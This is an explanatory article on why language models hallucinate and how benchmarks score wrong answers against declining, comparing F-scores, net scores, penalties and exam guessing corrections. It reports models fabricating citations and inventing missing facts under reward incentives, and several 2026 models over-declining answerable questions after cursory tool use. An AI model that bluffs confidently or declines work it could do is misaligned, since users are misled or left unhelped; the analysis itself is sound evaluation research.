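A comparison of two small OpenAI models shows how much accuracy can leave out. Kalai and colleagues tested both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They ran each model first without mentioning the scoring, then with an instruction to make its best guess because only right answers would earn credit. The coverage and selective risk below are calculated from their figures.

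| Model | Scoring rule | Right | Wrong | Declined | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Not stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 36.8% | 57% |
| o4-mini | Not stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 97.4% | 79% |
| GPT-5-mini | Told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 98.5% | 78% |
| o4-mini | Told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 80% |

With no rule stated, o4-mini is 4.6 points more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. Even a small penalty, anything above about 0.08 points per wrong answer, would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

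When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate, by 21.8% to 20.2%, so its lower score in the first test was not a sign that it knew less. Having to guess raised its coverage by 61.7 points but its share of right answers by only 5.8 points. If its replies to the other questions stayed about the same, roughly 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave in the first test. By Chow's rule, declining those questions was the better choice for any penalty above about 0.1.

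OpenAI had earlier published a comparison of o4-mini with a model it called gpt-5-thinking-mini. On the same questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini was right 22% of the time and wrong 26%, while o4-mini was right 24% of the time and wrong 75%. These percentages differ from those in the *Nature* paper, but the model with far more errors again has slightly higher accuracy.

The same happens when one model becomes more cautious. The answer-twice check that Kalai and colleagues used cut both errors and accuracy on all four of the larger models they tested, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

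### Where the unknown answers come from

Guessing matters because models don't know all the answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining leaves gaps in a model's knowledge even when the training text contains no errors. They quantify these gaps with the "singleton rate", the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once.

Suppose the training text contains many statements about people's birthdays, and 20% of them are about someone whose birthday appears only once. With so many birthdays appearing only once, the text probably leaves out many others. Statisticians have long used the share of items that appear once to estimate the chance that the next item drawn will be new, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Here it implies that about 20% of birthday statements in similar text will be about people whose birthdays never appeared in training.

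The model cannot work out those dates, because birthdays follow no pattern. But pretraining teaches it to imitate text, and text that mentions a birthday usually gives a date. For an unknown person, the model therefore spreads its probability over 365 dates, of which 364 are wrong. Its error rate on birthdays is close to 20%.

The errors mainly concern facts that the model never saw. It may well have memorised the facts it saw once, which matter only because their number is used to estimate how many facts are missing. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is barely higher than the singleton rate, so the estimate is about as good as it can be in this setting.

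The formal result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the singleton rate, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. The third term is large unless N is huge. With s = 20% and δ = 0, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8% for a million training examples and about 18% for 100 million.

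The term δ compares the total probability that the model gives to its more likely responses with the total that the training text gives to the same responses. If the totals differed, the model could lower its training loss by scaling those probabilities up or down, which is why Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes from a lecture by Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) use an extreme case to show why the bound needs δ. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, whatever the singleton rate, but the bound still holds because that model is badly miscalibrated, with a δ close to 1.

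The result also assumes that each question has a single right answer, chosen at random and independently of the answers to other questions, and that this answer can be written in only one way. It further assumes that users ask the same mix of questions as the training text contains. Few real questions meet all these assumptions. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher when some of them fail, for example when the training text contains mistakes, and they cite experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely support the link between singletons and hallucination. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper on an earlier version of the framework, points out that researchers can estimate both the unseen share and the miscalibration only indirectly.

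Models have often invented references, a well-known kind of hallucination that the singleton rate does not explain. Authors and journals publicise articles in many places, so references should have a low singleton rate. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

The bound relies on the model being calibrated, and later training can move a model away from calibration, so the bound does not make hallucination inevitable after pretraining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the preprint, Vempala says that later training could in principle remove hallucination completely. The incentive argument is meant to explain why later training has not done so.

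### From leaderboards to model behaviour

Observation 1 describes the best strategy for someone who knows the scoring rule and wants a high score. A language model answering a user's question is not taking a test, and a leaderboard cannot change the model by itself. OpenAI accepts that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but says they motivate developers to build models that guess. Ravikumar distinguishes between the signal a model receives in training, the use of benchmarks to choose between finished models, and the decisions companies make about their products. The evidence differs a good deal among these three.

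The argument is strongest for training. Developers often improve a model's reasoning by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many problems and responses that earn a reward become more likely. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, the incentive in Observation 1 acts on the model directly. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) tested this by training four small open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every problem included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer, but all the problems had answers, so that reply never earned a reward. After training, the models declined far fewer unanswerable questions, with reductions of more than 80% in some cases. Qwen2.5-7B declined only 1% of a set of unanswerable mathematics problems.

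Shi and colleagues then repeated the training but replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions, on which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The same model now declined 73% of the unanswerable mathematics problems, and 94% of a set of unanswerable factual questions unrelated to mathematics. Two of the other models changed about as much. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, still declined only 1% of the mathematics problems.

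Because the training method stayed the same, this is good evidence that the pattern of rewards caused the change. But the tests used questions that nobody could answer, while Observation 1 is mostly about questions that have answers the model has not learned. The evidence is also about training rewards, which match leaderboard scoring only where developers train on problems that resemble the benchmarks and grade them right or wrong in the same way.

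Ravikumar points out that this happens with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems used both as a benchmark and for training. He cites a study by Yin and colleagues in which training on GSM8K made models more likely to call nonexistent software tools in tests unrelated to mathematics. He also cites AbstentionBench's finding that training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, though that average covers only two pairs of models.

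In another common form of training, human raters compare replies, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent replies to hedged ones. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which an evaluator tries to pick the better-informed of several replies, and derives predictions about hallucination from that choice alone. If human preferences are an important cause of guessing, changing how benchmarks are scored would remove only part of the incentive.

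Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tried to separate the effect of rewards from the effect of missing knowledge, which he says Kalai and colleagues did not do empirically. He registered his predictions in advance and put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to open models at different stages of training. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before the later stages of training to 56.7% after them. Asking for sources sharply increased fabrication in the fully trained models, but generally not in those that had only been pretrained.

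But Naboulsi predicted that later training would increase fabrication most where it was most tempting, and that prediction was wrong. His answer to whether rewards are to blame is "possibly, but not proven", because the models may have just learned to follow instructions, including requests for sources. He says proof would require changing the reward during training. Shi and colleagues did roughly that, but for mathematics problems rather than citations.

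The evidence that developers choose between finished models in a way that favours guessing is indirect. Kalai and colleagues say that developers optimise benchmark scores throughout development, including when selecting data and algorithms. Three of the four wrote the paper at OpenAI and may well know this first-hand, but they do not describe a case in which a developer dropped a more cautious model because its accuracy was lower.

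The preprint documents which benchmark results companies advertise. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro included GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI has published results on several of the same tests. The preprint also cites Stanford's 2025 AI Index, according to which hallucination benchmarks have been slow to gain adoption. One plausible inference is that companies also use the results they advertise to decide which model to release.

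There is also evidence that right-or-wrong grading is only one of several pressures on how often a model guesses. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the SimpleQA questions when nobody had mentioned the scoring, although Kalai and colleagues write in the preprint that language models are always in "test-taking" mode. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though the older model was more accurate on that test. Kalai and colleagues also say that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, a period in which accuracy dominated the leaderboards. Ravikumar concludes that training for honesty partly makes up for what the benchmarks fail to reward.

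### Is the architecture to blame instead?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive explanation. They argue that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, only continues text by following statistical patterns and has no access to the world that the text describes. In their view, a model cannot withhold an answer because it must always produce some text, and it cannot detect gaps in its knowledge because a low probability only means that a phrase is unusual. A model may learn to write "I don't know" as another pattern, but better benchmarks could not make it do so when it is warranted.

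The point about withholding is weak, because a model can decline by writing "I don't know", which is itself text. Ackermann and Emanuilov also accept that incentives may reduce the number of guesses. Their stronger claim is that a model cannot tell when to decline. The SimpleQA results count against this, since GPT-5-mini was right on 43% of the questions it chose to answer and on about 9% of those it answered only when told to guess. Chow's rule needs only a signal that correlates with being right, and the score doesn't depend on whether that signal amounts to knowledge. The signal was still far from perfect, since more than half of the answers GPT-5-mini chose to give were wrong.

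Ackermann and Emanuilov also rely on experiments with a "Licensing Oracle", a separate component that checks statements against an outside source and blocks those it cannot confirm. It prevented every false answer in their tests. This is good evidence for outside checks, but we can't infer from it how much a different training reward would have achieved without such a check.

The two sides also disagree less on this point than the title of the rebuttal suggests. To show that hallucination is avoidable, Kalai and colleagues imagine in the preprint a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. That system also gets its reliability from outside the language model, and its coverage is very low because it declines most questions.

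Ravikumar takes a position between the two. He cites a theorem by Bastounis and colleagues, according to which a system that reasons consistently across different wordings of a question, and always answers, must hallucinate infinitely often on some classes of problem. To avoid this, the system needs some means of giving up. He doesn't apply the theorem directly to current models, which do not reason that consistently. He still takes it as a reason to think that new benchmark rules are necessary but not sufficient. A benchmark can reward a model for giving up at the right times, but the model still needs a way to determine when to do so.

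### Users do not state a scoring rule either

Kalai and colleagues want evaluators to tell the model how they will score errors and abstentions. But they concede that tests with unstated rules have "ecological validity", meaning they resemble real use. People who ask a chatbot a question rarely say how sure it must be before it answers. A model could learn to decline whenever a prompt mentions a penalty and keep guessing otherwise, and only a test with unstated rules would reveal this.

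An accuracy benchmark is therefore flawed because it scores wrong answers as if they did no harm, not because of what the prompt leaves out. Someone still has to decide how much harm to assume, and the same question can call for different thresholds. In Horokh and Rizzo's example, a wrong birthday is usually harmless but could be serious if a hospital needed the date to confirm a patient's treatment. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but do not specify by how much.

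Whether GPT-5-mini declined too many SimpleQA questions or too few depends on how many points a wrong answer loses compared with declining. If it loses none, the model should have answered every question. If it loses as many as a right answer gains, the model should have declined more often, because it got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, which scores lower than declining them all.

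## How current benchmarks score a non-answer

Most leading benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", but a smaller group counts it separately from a wrong answer. These benchmarks combine the counts in different ways, and the formula determines how sure a model should be before it answers.

### SimpleQA and the F-score

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, a benchmark OpenAI released in late 2024. People wrote its questions to have a single answer that would not change over time. They kept a question only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI's models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. Error rates on SimpleQA are therefore much higher than one would expect in ordinary use.

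A language model compares each reply with a reference answer and grades it as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues publish all three shares and combine them into an F-score, which is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted questions that the model got right. If the test has N questions, and the model attempts A of them and gets C right, these two shares are C/N and C/A, so

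F = 2 / (N/C + A/C) = 2C / (N + A).

Suppose the model is considering one more answer, which has a probability p of being right. Giving it adds p to the expected number of right answers and 1 to the number of attempts. The score rises on average if

2(C + p) / (N + A + 1) > 2C / (N + A).

Multiplying out leaves p(N + A) > C, and so

p > C / (N + A) = F/2.

The threshold is half the model's own F-score, so it can never exceed 0.5. Wei and colleagues warn that a guess always helps when the model is at least 50% sure, but for most models much less certainty is enough. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proved the matching result for classifiers in general, that with calibrated probabilities the best threshold is half the best achievable F-score. It also showed that a classifier with no useful information should label every case positive. Similarly,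 a model whose confidence score is worthless should answer every question to maximize its F-score, even if only 5% of its answers are right.

If the confidences in the running example were true probabilities, the F-score would be highest, at 0.63, with eight questions answered. Half of that is 0.32, which falls between the confidences for question 8 (0.40) and question 9 (0.30).

Because the threshold depends on the F-score, the rule encourages weaker models to guess more. Four models from the original SimpleQA results illustrate this. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

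| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | F-score | Threshold (F/2) | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.4% | 19% | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 35.0% | 18% | −7.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% | 8.6% | 4% | −81.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 8.2% | 4% | −14.5 |

GPT-4o-mini answered nine in ten questions incorrectly and Claude 3 Haiku two in ten, yet GPT-4o-mini has a slightly higher F-score. If each wrong answer lost a point, the more cautious model would score higher in both pairs.

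The F-score is still an improvement on accuracy. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on a cleaned set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions. GPT-5 Mini had lower accuracy than o4-mini, 17.3% compared with 23.0%, but a higher F-score, 24.6% compared with 23.4%. The F-scores differ by only 1.2 points, although o4-mini gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Both models answered from memory. With search and other tools, scores on this set are nearly perfect, so it can't measure how well an answer engine declines to answer.

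Wei and colleagues suggest a fixed penalty for wrong answers as a way to close the loophole. The next benchmark adopts that idea.

### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, launched the AA-Omniscience benchmark in November 2025. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). A system built on GPT-5 generated the questions from authoritative sources. The models answer without tools and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better.

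A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and declining earns 0. A fourth grade, for a reply that is accurate but not at the required level of detail, also earns 0. One example is "25" when the answer is 24.8. The Omniscience Index is the average score multiplied by 100:

index = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions.

By Chow's rule, a penalty of 1 means the model should answer when its confidence is above 50%. At launch, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, led by Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8. A model that declined every question would have come fourth, but it would have come last under the F-score because it would have had no right answers.

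Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which often causes confusion. Its formula is

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined).

The denominator contains every reply that is not correct. Selective risk instead divides the number of wrong answers by the number of answers given. The running example shows how much the two measures can differ.

| Measure | All ten questions answered | Answered only above 0.5 |
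|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, declined | 6, 4, 0 | 5, 1, 4 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Selective risk | 40% | 17% |
| F-score | 60% | 62.5% |
| Omniscience Index | 20 | 40 |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 20% |

A system that answers every question, with no partly right answers, has a hallucination rate of 100% even if it makes only one mistake in a thousand questions. A high rate therefore doesn't mean that most of the answers are wrong. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports an accuracy of 53% and a hallucination rate of 88%. It defines the rate as the share of false responses among all incorrect attempts, which, taken literally, would always be 100%. The published figures imply that Gemini 3 Pro gave wrong answers to 88% of the 47% of questions it didn't get right, or about 41% of the total. Leaving aside partly right replies, about 44% of its answers were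 wrong.

The rate can also rank models differently from selective risk. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate at launch, 26%, with an accuracy of 16%. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had a rate of 81% and an accuracy of 39%. By the same calculation, about 58% of Haiku's answers and about 56% of GPT-5's were wrong, though Haiku gave far fewer answers.

An extra right answer can even raise the hallucination rate. If the system in the right-hand column of the table also gave its right answer to question 9, selective risk would fall from 17% to 14%, but the hallucination rate would rise from 20% to 25% because the denominator would include one fewer declined question. The rate is useful more narrowly, for showing how often a model that does not give the right answer gives a wrong one instead of declining.

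### The standings on 1 November 2026

Accuracy and the index have ranked models differently from the start. The launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), lists Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the most accurate models, and Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 as the highest scorers on the index.

The results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, had these leaders on 1 November 2026. It now calls the index the "net score".

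| Measure | Leading results |
|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon 54, Claude Opus 5.5 48, Claude Fable 5.1 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 68%, Claude Opus 5.5 66% |
| Hallucination rate (lowest first) | Gemini 4 Argon 4%, Gemini 4 Carbon 11%, Command A+ 14% |

The net score is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, so Claude Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. For Gemini 4 Carbon, a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly. Carbon got fewer questions right than Fable but made far fewer mistakes. Of the questions it answered, it got about 7% wrong, compared with about 24% for Fable. Fable would have scored higher if each wrong answer had lost less than about half a point instead of a full point.

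Gemini 4 Argon's net score was outside the top three despite its 4%, so it can't have answered more than about half of the questions correctly. It must have declined or only partly answered nearly all the rest.

Artificial Analysis moved to version 1.1 in October 2026 and removed "saturated" questions, which had become too easy to distinguish between models. Most models' net scores fell as a result. Hallucination rates should have changed much less, because they exclude questions the model answers correctly. The new scores are not directly comparable with those from 2025, but because the questions became harder, the rise in the top score from 4.8 to 54 within a year if anything understates the improvement. A model that declines every question still scores 0, which is now far below the leaders.

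### Humanity's Last Exam and calibration error

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert questions and ranks models by accuracy, with no credit for declining to answer. It also publishes a calibration error, which compares models' stated confidence with how often they are right. In results from 2025 that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, every model scored below 30% accuracy and most had a calibration error above 70%. The benchmark's creators describe a large error as loosely indicative of hallucination.

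A large calibration error shows that a model claims too much certainty, but the measure does not count false answers. A model that is always wrong has no calibration error if it states 0% confidence each time. Kalai and colleagues point out that withholding such answers may be better, because some users ignore warnings of low confidence.

Calibration error can also fall with no change in how a model expresses doubt. A model that always claims 95% confidence has an error of 70 points when 25% of its answers are right and 35 points when 60% are right. The error halves because more answers are right, but the model's stated confidence still doesn't distinguish doubtful answers from the rest.

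Wei and colleagues tested calibration on SimpleQA by asking models to state their confidence, and all of them overstated it. They also asked each question 100 times and measured how often the most common answer appeared. For o1-preview, that frequency roughly matched its accuracy. A poor calibration score can therefore reflect how a tester measures confidence as much as how well the model can detect that it may be wrong.

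### AbstentionBench

The questions in the benchmarks above have answers, so a model should decline only when it lacks the answer. AbstentionBench mostly tests whether models can detect that a question has no definite answer as it stands. Kirichenko and colleagues reviewed 82 datasets and assembled the benchmark, which contains 20 datasets and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They made some of these questions by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. The original problems remain in the test as answerable counterparts.

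AbstentionBench mainly measures recall, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines. In tests of 20 models, recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical cases with missing details. Model size made little difference. The Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had nearly the same average recall.

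In the comparison that found a 24% drop in abstention after training for reasoning, the reasoning models often invented the missing information. Some expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. Letting the models reason for longer made them more accurate on answerable questions but generally even less likely to abstain. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models have internal signs that a problem is unsolvable, but their replies don't reflect this.

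*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) reports similar results from a later test with robots. The test gave models 6,069 pairs of an image and an instruction that a robot should not simply carry out. Models declined 41.3% of the time when the instruction named an object that was not in the image, but only 2.6% of the time when the instruction could refer to more than one object. Within the GPT-5.4 family, model size again mattered little, and more reasoning effort made models decline less often.

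Recall alone would reward a system that declines everything. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also measure precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were on unanswerable questions, but they concentrate on recall because precision was generally high. A system that always abstains can still do fairly well on an F-score, which combines the two. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* used a sample of 8,220 AbstentionBench questions, of which 44.7% were unanswerable. Declining every question in that sample gives a recall of 100%, a precision of 45% and an F-score of 62%.

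Precision is also an imperfect measure of over-abstention, because AbstentionBench classes questions only as answerable or unanswerable. If a model declines an answerable question because it does not know the answer, its precision falls, even if it would otherwise have answered wrongly.

### Newer models and over-abstention

Focusing on recall was reasonable when models rarely declined answerable questions, but several models from 2026 do so very often. *EarthRecord* (2026), a benchmark in which models use tools to study satellite images, counts declining as right on the 12 questions with insufficient evidence and as wrong on all others. Each model attempted every question three times. The last column covers questions that ask the model to recognise something in the images.

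| Model | Declined when evidence was insufficient | Declined recognition questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 of 36 runs | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 of 36 | 4.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 36 of 36 | 29.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 of 36 | 38.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 of 36 | 0.0% |

The top four models look almost identical in the first column, though 12 questions are too few to rule out real differences. The second column separates them clearly. When GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol declined recognition questions, they had usually stopped after two or three tool calls, without looking at an image or collecting the evidence they needed.

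*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested whether models decline multiple-choice questions because the right option is missing. Eight models answered the same questions with the right option present and with a wrong option in its place. With the right option present, rates of declining ranged from 0.0% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 63.0% for Astra. Replacing it raised the rates by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models. Models that declined often therefore mostly did so whether or not the right option was present.

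To measure how many declined questions a model would have answered correctly, a tester has to ask the same questions again without letting it decline. *FinCutBench* (2026) did this with 1,800 multiple-choice questions about financial events from January to September 2026. The net scores below are calculated from its results and deduct one point for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right when forced to choose | Right with "I don't know" allowed | Declined | Right among answers given | Net score, forced | Net score, free to decline |
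|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.8% | 3.5% | 96.4% | 98.4% | 7.6 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.7% | 9.5% | 87.4% | 75.6% | −16.6 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 38.0% | 18.9% | 63.7% | 52.2% | −24.0 | 1.5 |

Astra's few answers were almost all correct, but it declined so many questions that it would have scored higher by answering everything, even if each wrong answer lost as many points as a correct one earned. Declining would have raised its score only if the penalty were more than about 1.1 times the reward. The other two models gained from declining. The questions have four options, so some of the correct answers Astra gave when forced to answer must have been lucky guesses.

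SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience have no second round of this kind. They penalise over-abstention only indirectly, because a model that abstains misses the points a right answer would have earned.

GPT-5.6 Sol declined 87.4% of the FinCutBench questions but only 0.2% of the questions about Arctic science when the right option was present. The subjects and instructions differed, so a model's rate on one benchmark is a poor guide to how often it will decline elsewhere.

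### How graders recognise a non-answer

An abstention is easy to identify in a multiple-choice test that includes "I don't know" as an option. When answers are free text, a grading model classifies each reply, and its instructions determine how it treats doubtful cases. SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified both illustrate their rules with sample replies to a question about the names of Barack Obama's children.

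| Reply | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Both names right, but "I'm not sure" | Correct | Correct |
| One name right, unsure of the other | Not attempted | Not attempted |
| A wrong name introduced by "it may be" | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Names unknown, but claims there are three children | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Three possible pairs of names, one of them right, with no choice between them | Incorrect | Not attempted |

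The original grader had applied the rule for lists of guesses inconsistently, so Haas and colleagues changed it. Under the new rule, a list counts as an answer only if the reply identifies one guess as its final answer. This prevents a model from earning credit by naming every possibility, but such a list is now not marked wrong either.

A model could also avoid penalties by giving vague answers, though it would earn no points for them. For example, both graders treat "around 100k" as not attempted when the right figure is 120,000.

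Graders for unanswerable questions define abstention more broadly. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) instructs its judge to count expressions of high uncertainty and replies that point out a problem with the question. Under those instructions, a right answer followed by "I'm not sure" might count as an abstention, whereas SimpleQA counts it as correct.

To check how often the grader makes mistakes, Wei and colleagues read 300 graded SimpleQA replies, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with only two of the grades. To find difficult cases, Haas and colleagues had the grader mark each reply ten times with a high degree of randomness, then read the replies whose marks varied most. One question asked how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department. The reference answer was seven, but the model replied that the series never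 gives a number. That reply withholds an answer and makes a false claim, so neither "incorrect" nor "not attempted" fits it perfectly.

### Wrong reference answers

Even a perfect grader gives the wrong mark if the reference answer is wrong. To estimate how often this happens in SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues had another person answer 1,000 of its questions and examined every answer that disagreed with the reference. They found real problems with 2.8% of the questions, such as contradictory sources or more than one right answer.

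Haas and colleagues found more. At one stage of cleaning, they removed 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions (12%), mostly because the questions were ambiguous or the sources disagreed. Part of the difference probably arises because they had earlier favored questions that three leading models all got wrong, and a question with a wrong reference answer is likely to be among those.

Allowing a margin of error for many numerical answers raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions. Before the change, a reply that gave the number of United Nations volunteers in 2019 as 8,333 was marked wrong because the reference answer was 8,282. Older benchmarks have similar problems. Ravikumar cites an audit by Gema and colleagues that found errors in 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, and in 57% of those on virology.

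Wrong reference answers matter more when mistakes lose points. Suppose a model knows every answer and 3% of the reference answers are wrong. Its accuracy is 97%. With a penalty of 9 for each mistake, its average score is 0.97 − 0.03 × 9 = 0.70, so it loses 30% of the possible points because of bad references. If more than 10% were wrong, it would score lower than a model that always abstains. A benchmark with a high penalty therefore needs a much lower rate of wrong reference answers than one that reports only accuracy.

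### What developers report

To apply a different penalty, a reader needs to know what share of questions a model got right, got wrong and declined, but developers do not always publish these figures. Kalai and colleagues note that accuracy is often the headline result for SimpleQA, although its creators did not intend this, and cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example. They also cite the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's 2026 report on the model's abilities and risks, which uses a net score with a penalty of 1. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-5-thinking-mini with o4-mini gave the shares of right and wrong answers separately. These examples are too few to establish what most developers do.

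A reader can't tell from a net score alone how many questions a model got wrong and how many it declined. A model that gets half of the questions right and half wrong scores zero, and so does one that declines everything. If there are no partly right answers, the reader can work out both numbers by also using accuracy. Accuracy minus the net score is the share of wrong answers, and the remaining questions are those the model declined.

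Ravikumar proposes that benchmarks score the three outcomes separately and always publish how often the model declines to answer. They should also publish the instructions given to the model, because a model such as GPT-5-mini can appear very cautious or hardly cautious at all, depending on whether the tester told it to guess.

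## Scoring rules that make declining worthwhile

A benchmark makes declining worthwhile by scoring a wrong answer below an abstention. If a right answer earns 1 point, its designers can deduct L points for a wrong answer and score an abstention as 0, or score a wrong answer as 0 and give t points for an abstention, where t = L/(1 + L).

To convert a score from the reward version to the penalty version, subtract t and divide by 1 − t:

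penalty score = (reward score − t) / (1 − t).

This turns the values 1, t and 0 into 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t), which equals −L. The running example gives these average scores per question:

| Error penalty L | Threshold t | Policy | Right, wrong, declined | Penalty score | Reward score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Answer all ten | 6, 4, 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | Answer above 0.5 | 5, 1, 4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
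| 3 | 0.75 | Answer all ten | 6, 4, 0 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | Answer above 0.75 | 3, 1, 6 | 0 | 0.75 |

Always abstaining scores 0 on the scale that penalizes wrong answers and t on the scale that rewards abstentions. At L = 3, the more cautious policy only matches those scores.

At any one threshold, the two versions rank systems identically but can give readers different impressions. Moon (2026) notes in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that on the reward scale, the possible gain over always abstaining shrinks as t rises. At t = 0.9, a system that never answers scores 0.9 and a perfect one scores 1, so a score of 0.88 looks excellent even though the system would have done better by never answering. On the penalty scale, a system that never answers scores 0 at every threshold, so any system that does worse has a negative score. Kalai and colleagues nevertheless use rewards in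 their experiments because the incentive is simpler to understand.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, subtract t from the reward score. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each answer then earns c − t and each abstention earns 0. The average over all questions is

coverage × (1 − selective risk − t),

which is positive only if the share of right answers among those given is above t. At t = 0.5, the running example scores 0.6 × (1 − 0.17 − 0.5) = 0.2.

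### Correction for guessing in exams

Examiners penalized people's wrong answers long before anyone applied such penalties to language models. On a multiple-choice question with k options, deducting 1/(k − 1) points for a wrong answer gives a blind guess an expected score of zero. Examiners call this a correction for guessing. The SAT, an American college entrance exam, had five options per question and deducted a quarter of a point for each wrong answer.

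That penalty implies a threshold of 0.25/1.25 = 20%, which is the success rate of a blind guess, so it removed the average gain from guessing blindly. A candidate who could rule out one option still gained about 0.06 points on average by guessing among the other four. As *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* points out, answering an SAT question therefore never lowered the expected score, so a candidate who wanted the highest average had no reason to skip.

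The College Board, which runs the SAT, dropped the correction when it redesigned the exam for 2016. Its *Test Specifications for the Redesigned SAT* (2015) gives three reasons: to make the test more straightforward, help students use their time efficiently, and remove test-taking strategies unrelated to what the exam measures. The redesign as a whole may also have had commercial reasons. Mark Schneider of the American Institutes for Research told Adams (2014), in *College Board Details New SAT Redesign With Release of Test Specs*, that the SAT was losing market share.

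The main objection was that encouraging guesses adds statistical noise to the scores, as EdSurge's *Do New SAT Scoring Rules Reward Guessing* (2014) reports from an article by Walt Hickey. Students who guess blindly on 20 four-option questions get five right on average, but about one in five of them gets fewer than three or more than seven. In Chance's *Musing About Changes in the SAT*, a former employee of the exam's main contractor expected the change to have only a small effect. That is plausible, because if every candidate answers all N questions and gets R right, the old score is R − (N − R)/4 = 1.25R − 0.25N, which ranks the candidates exactly as R does. The penalty can change the ranking only if some candidates skip questions.

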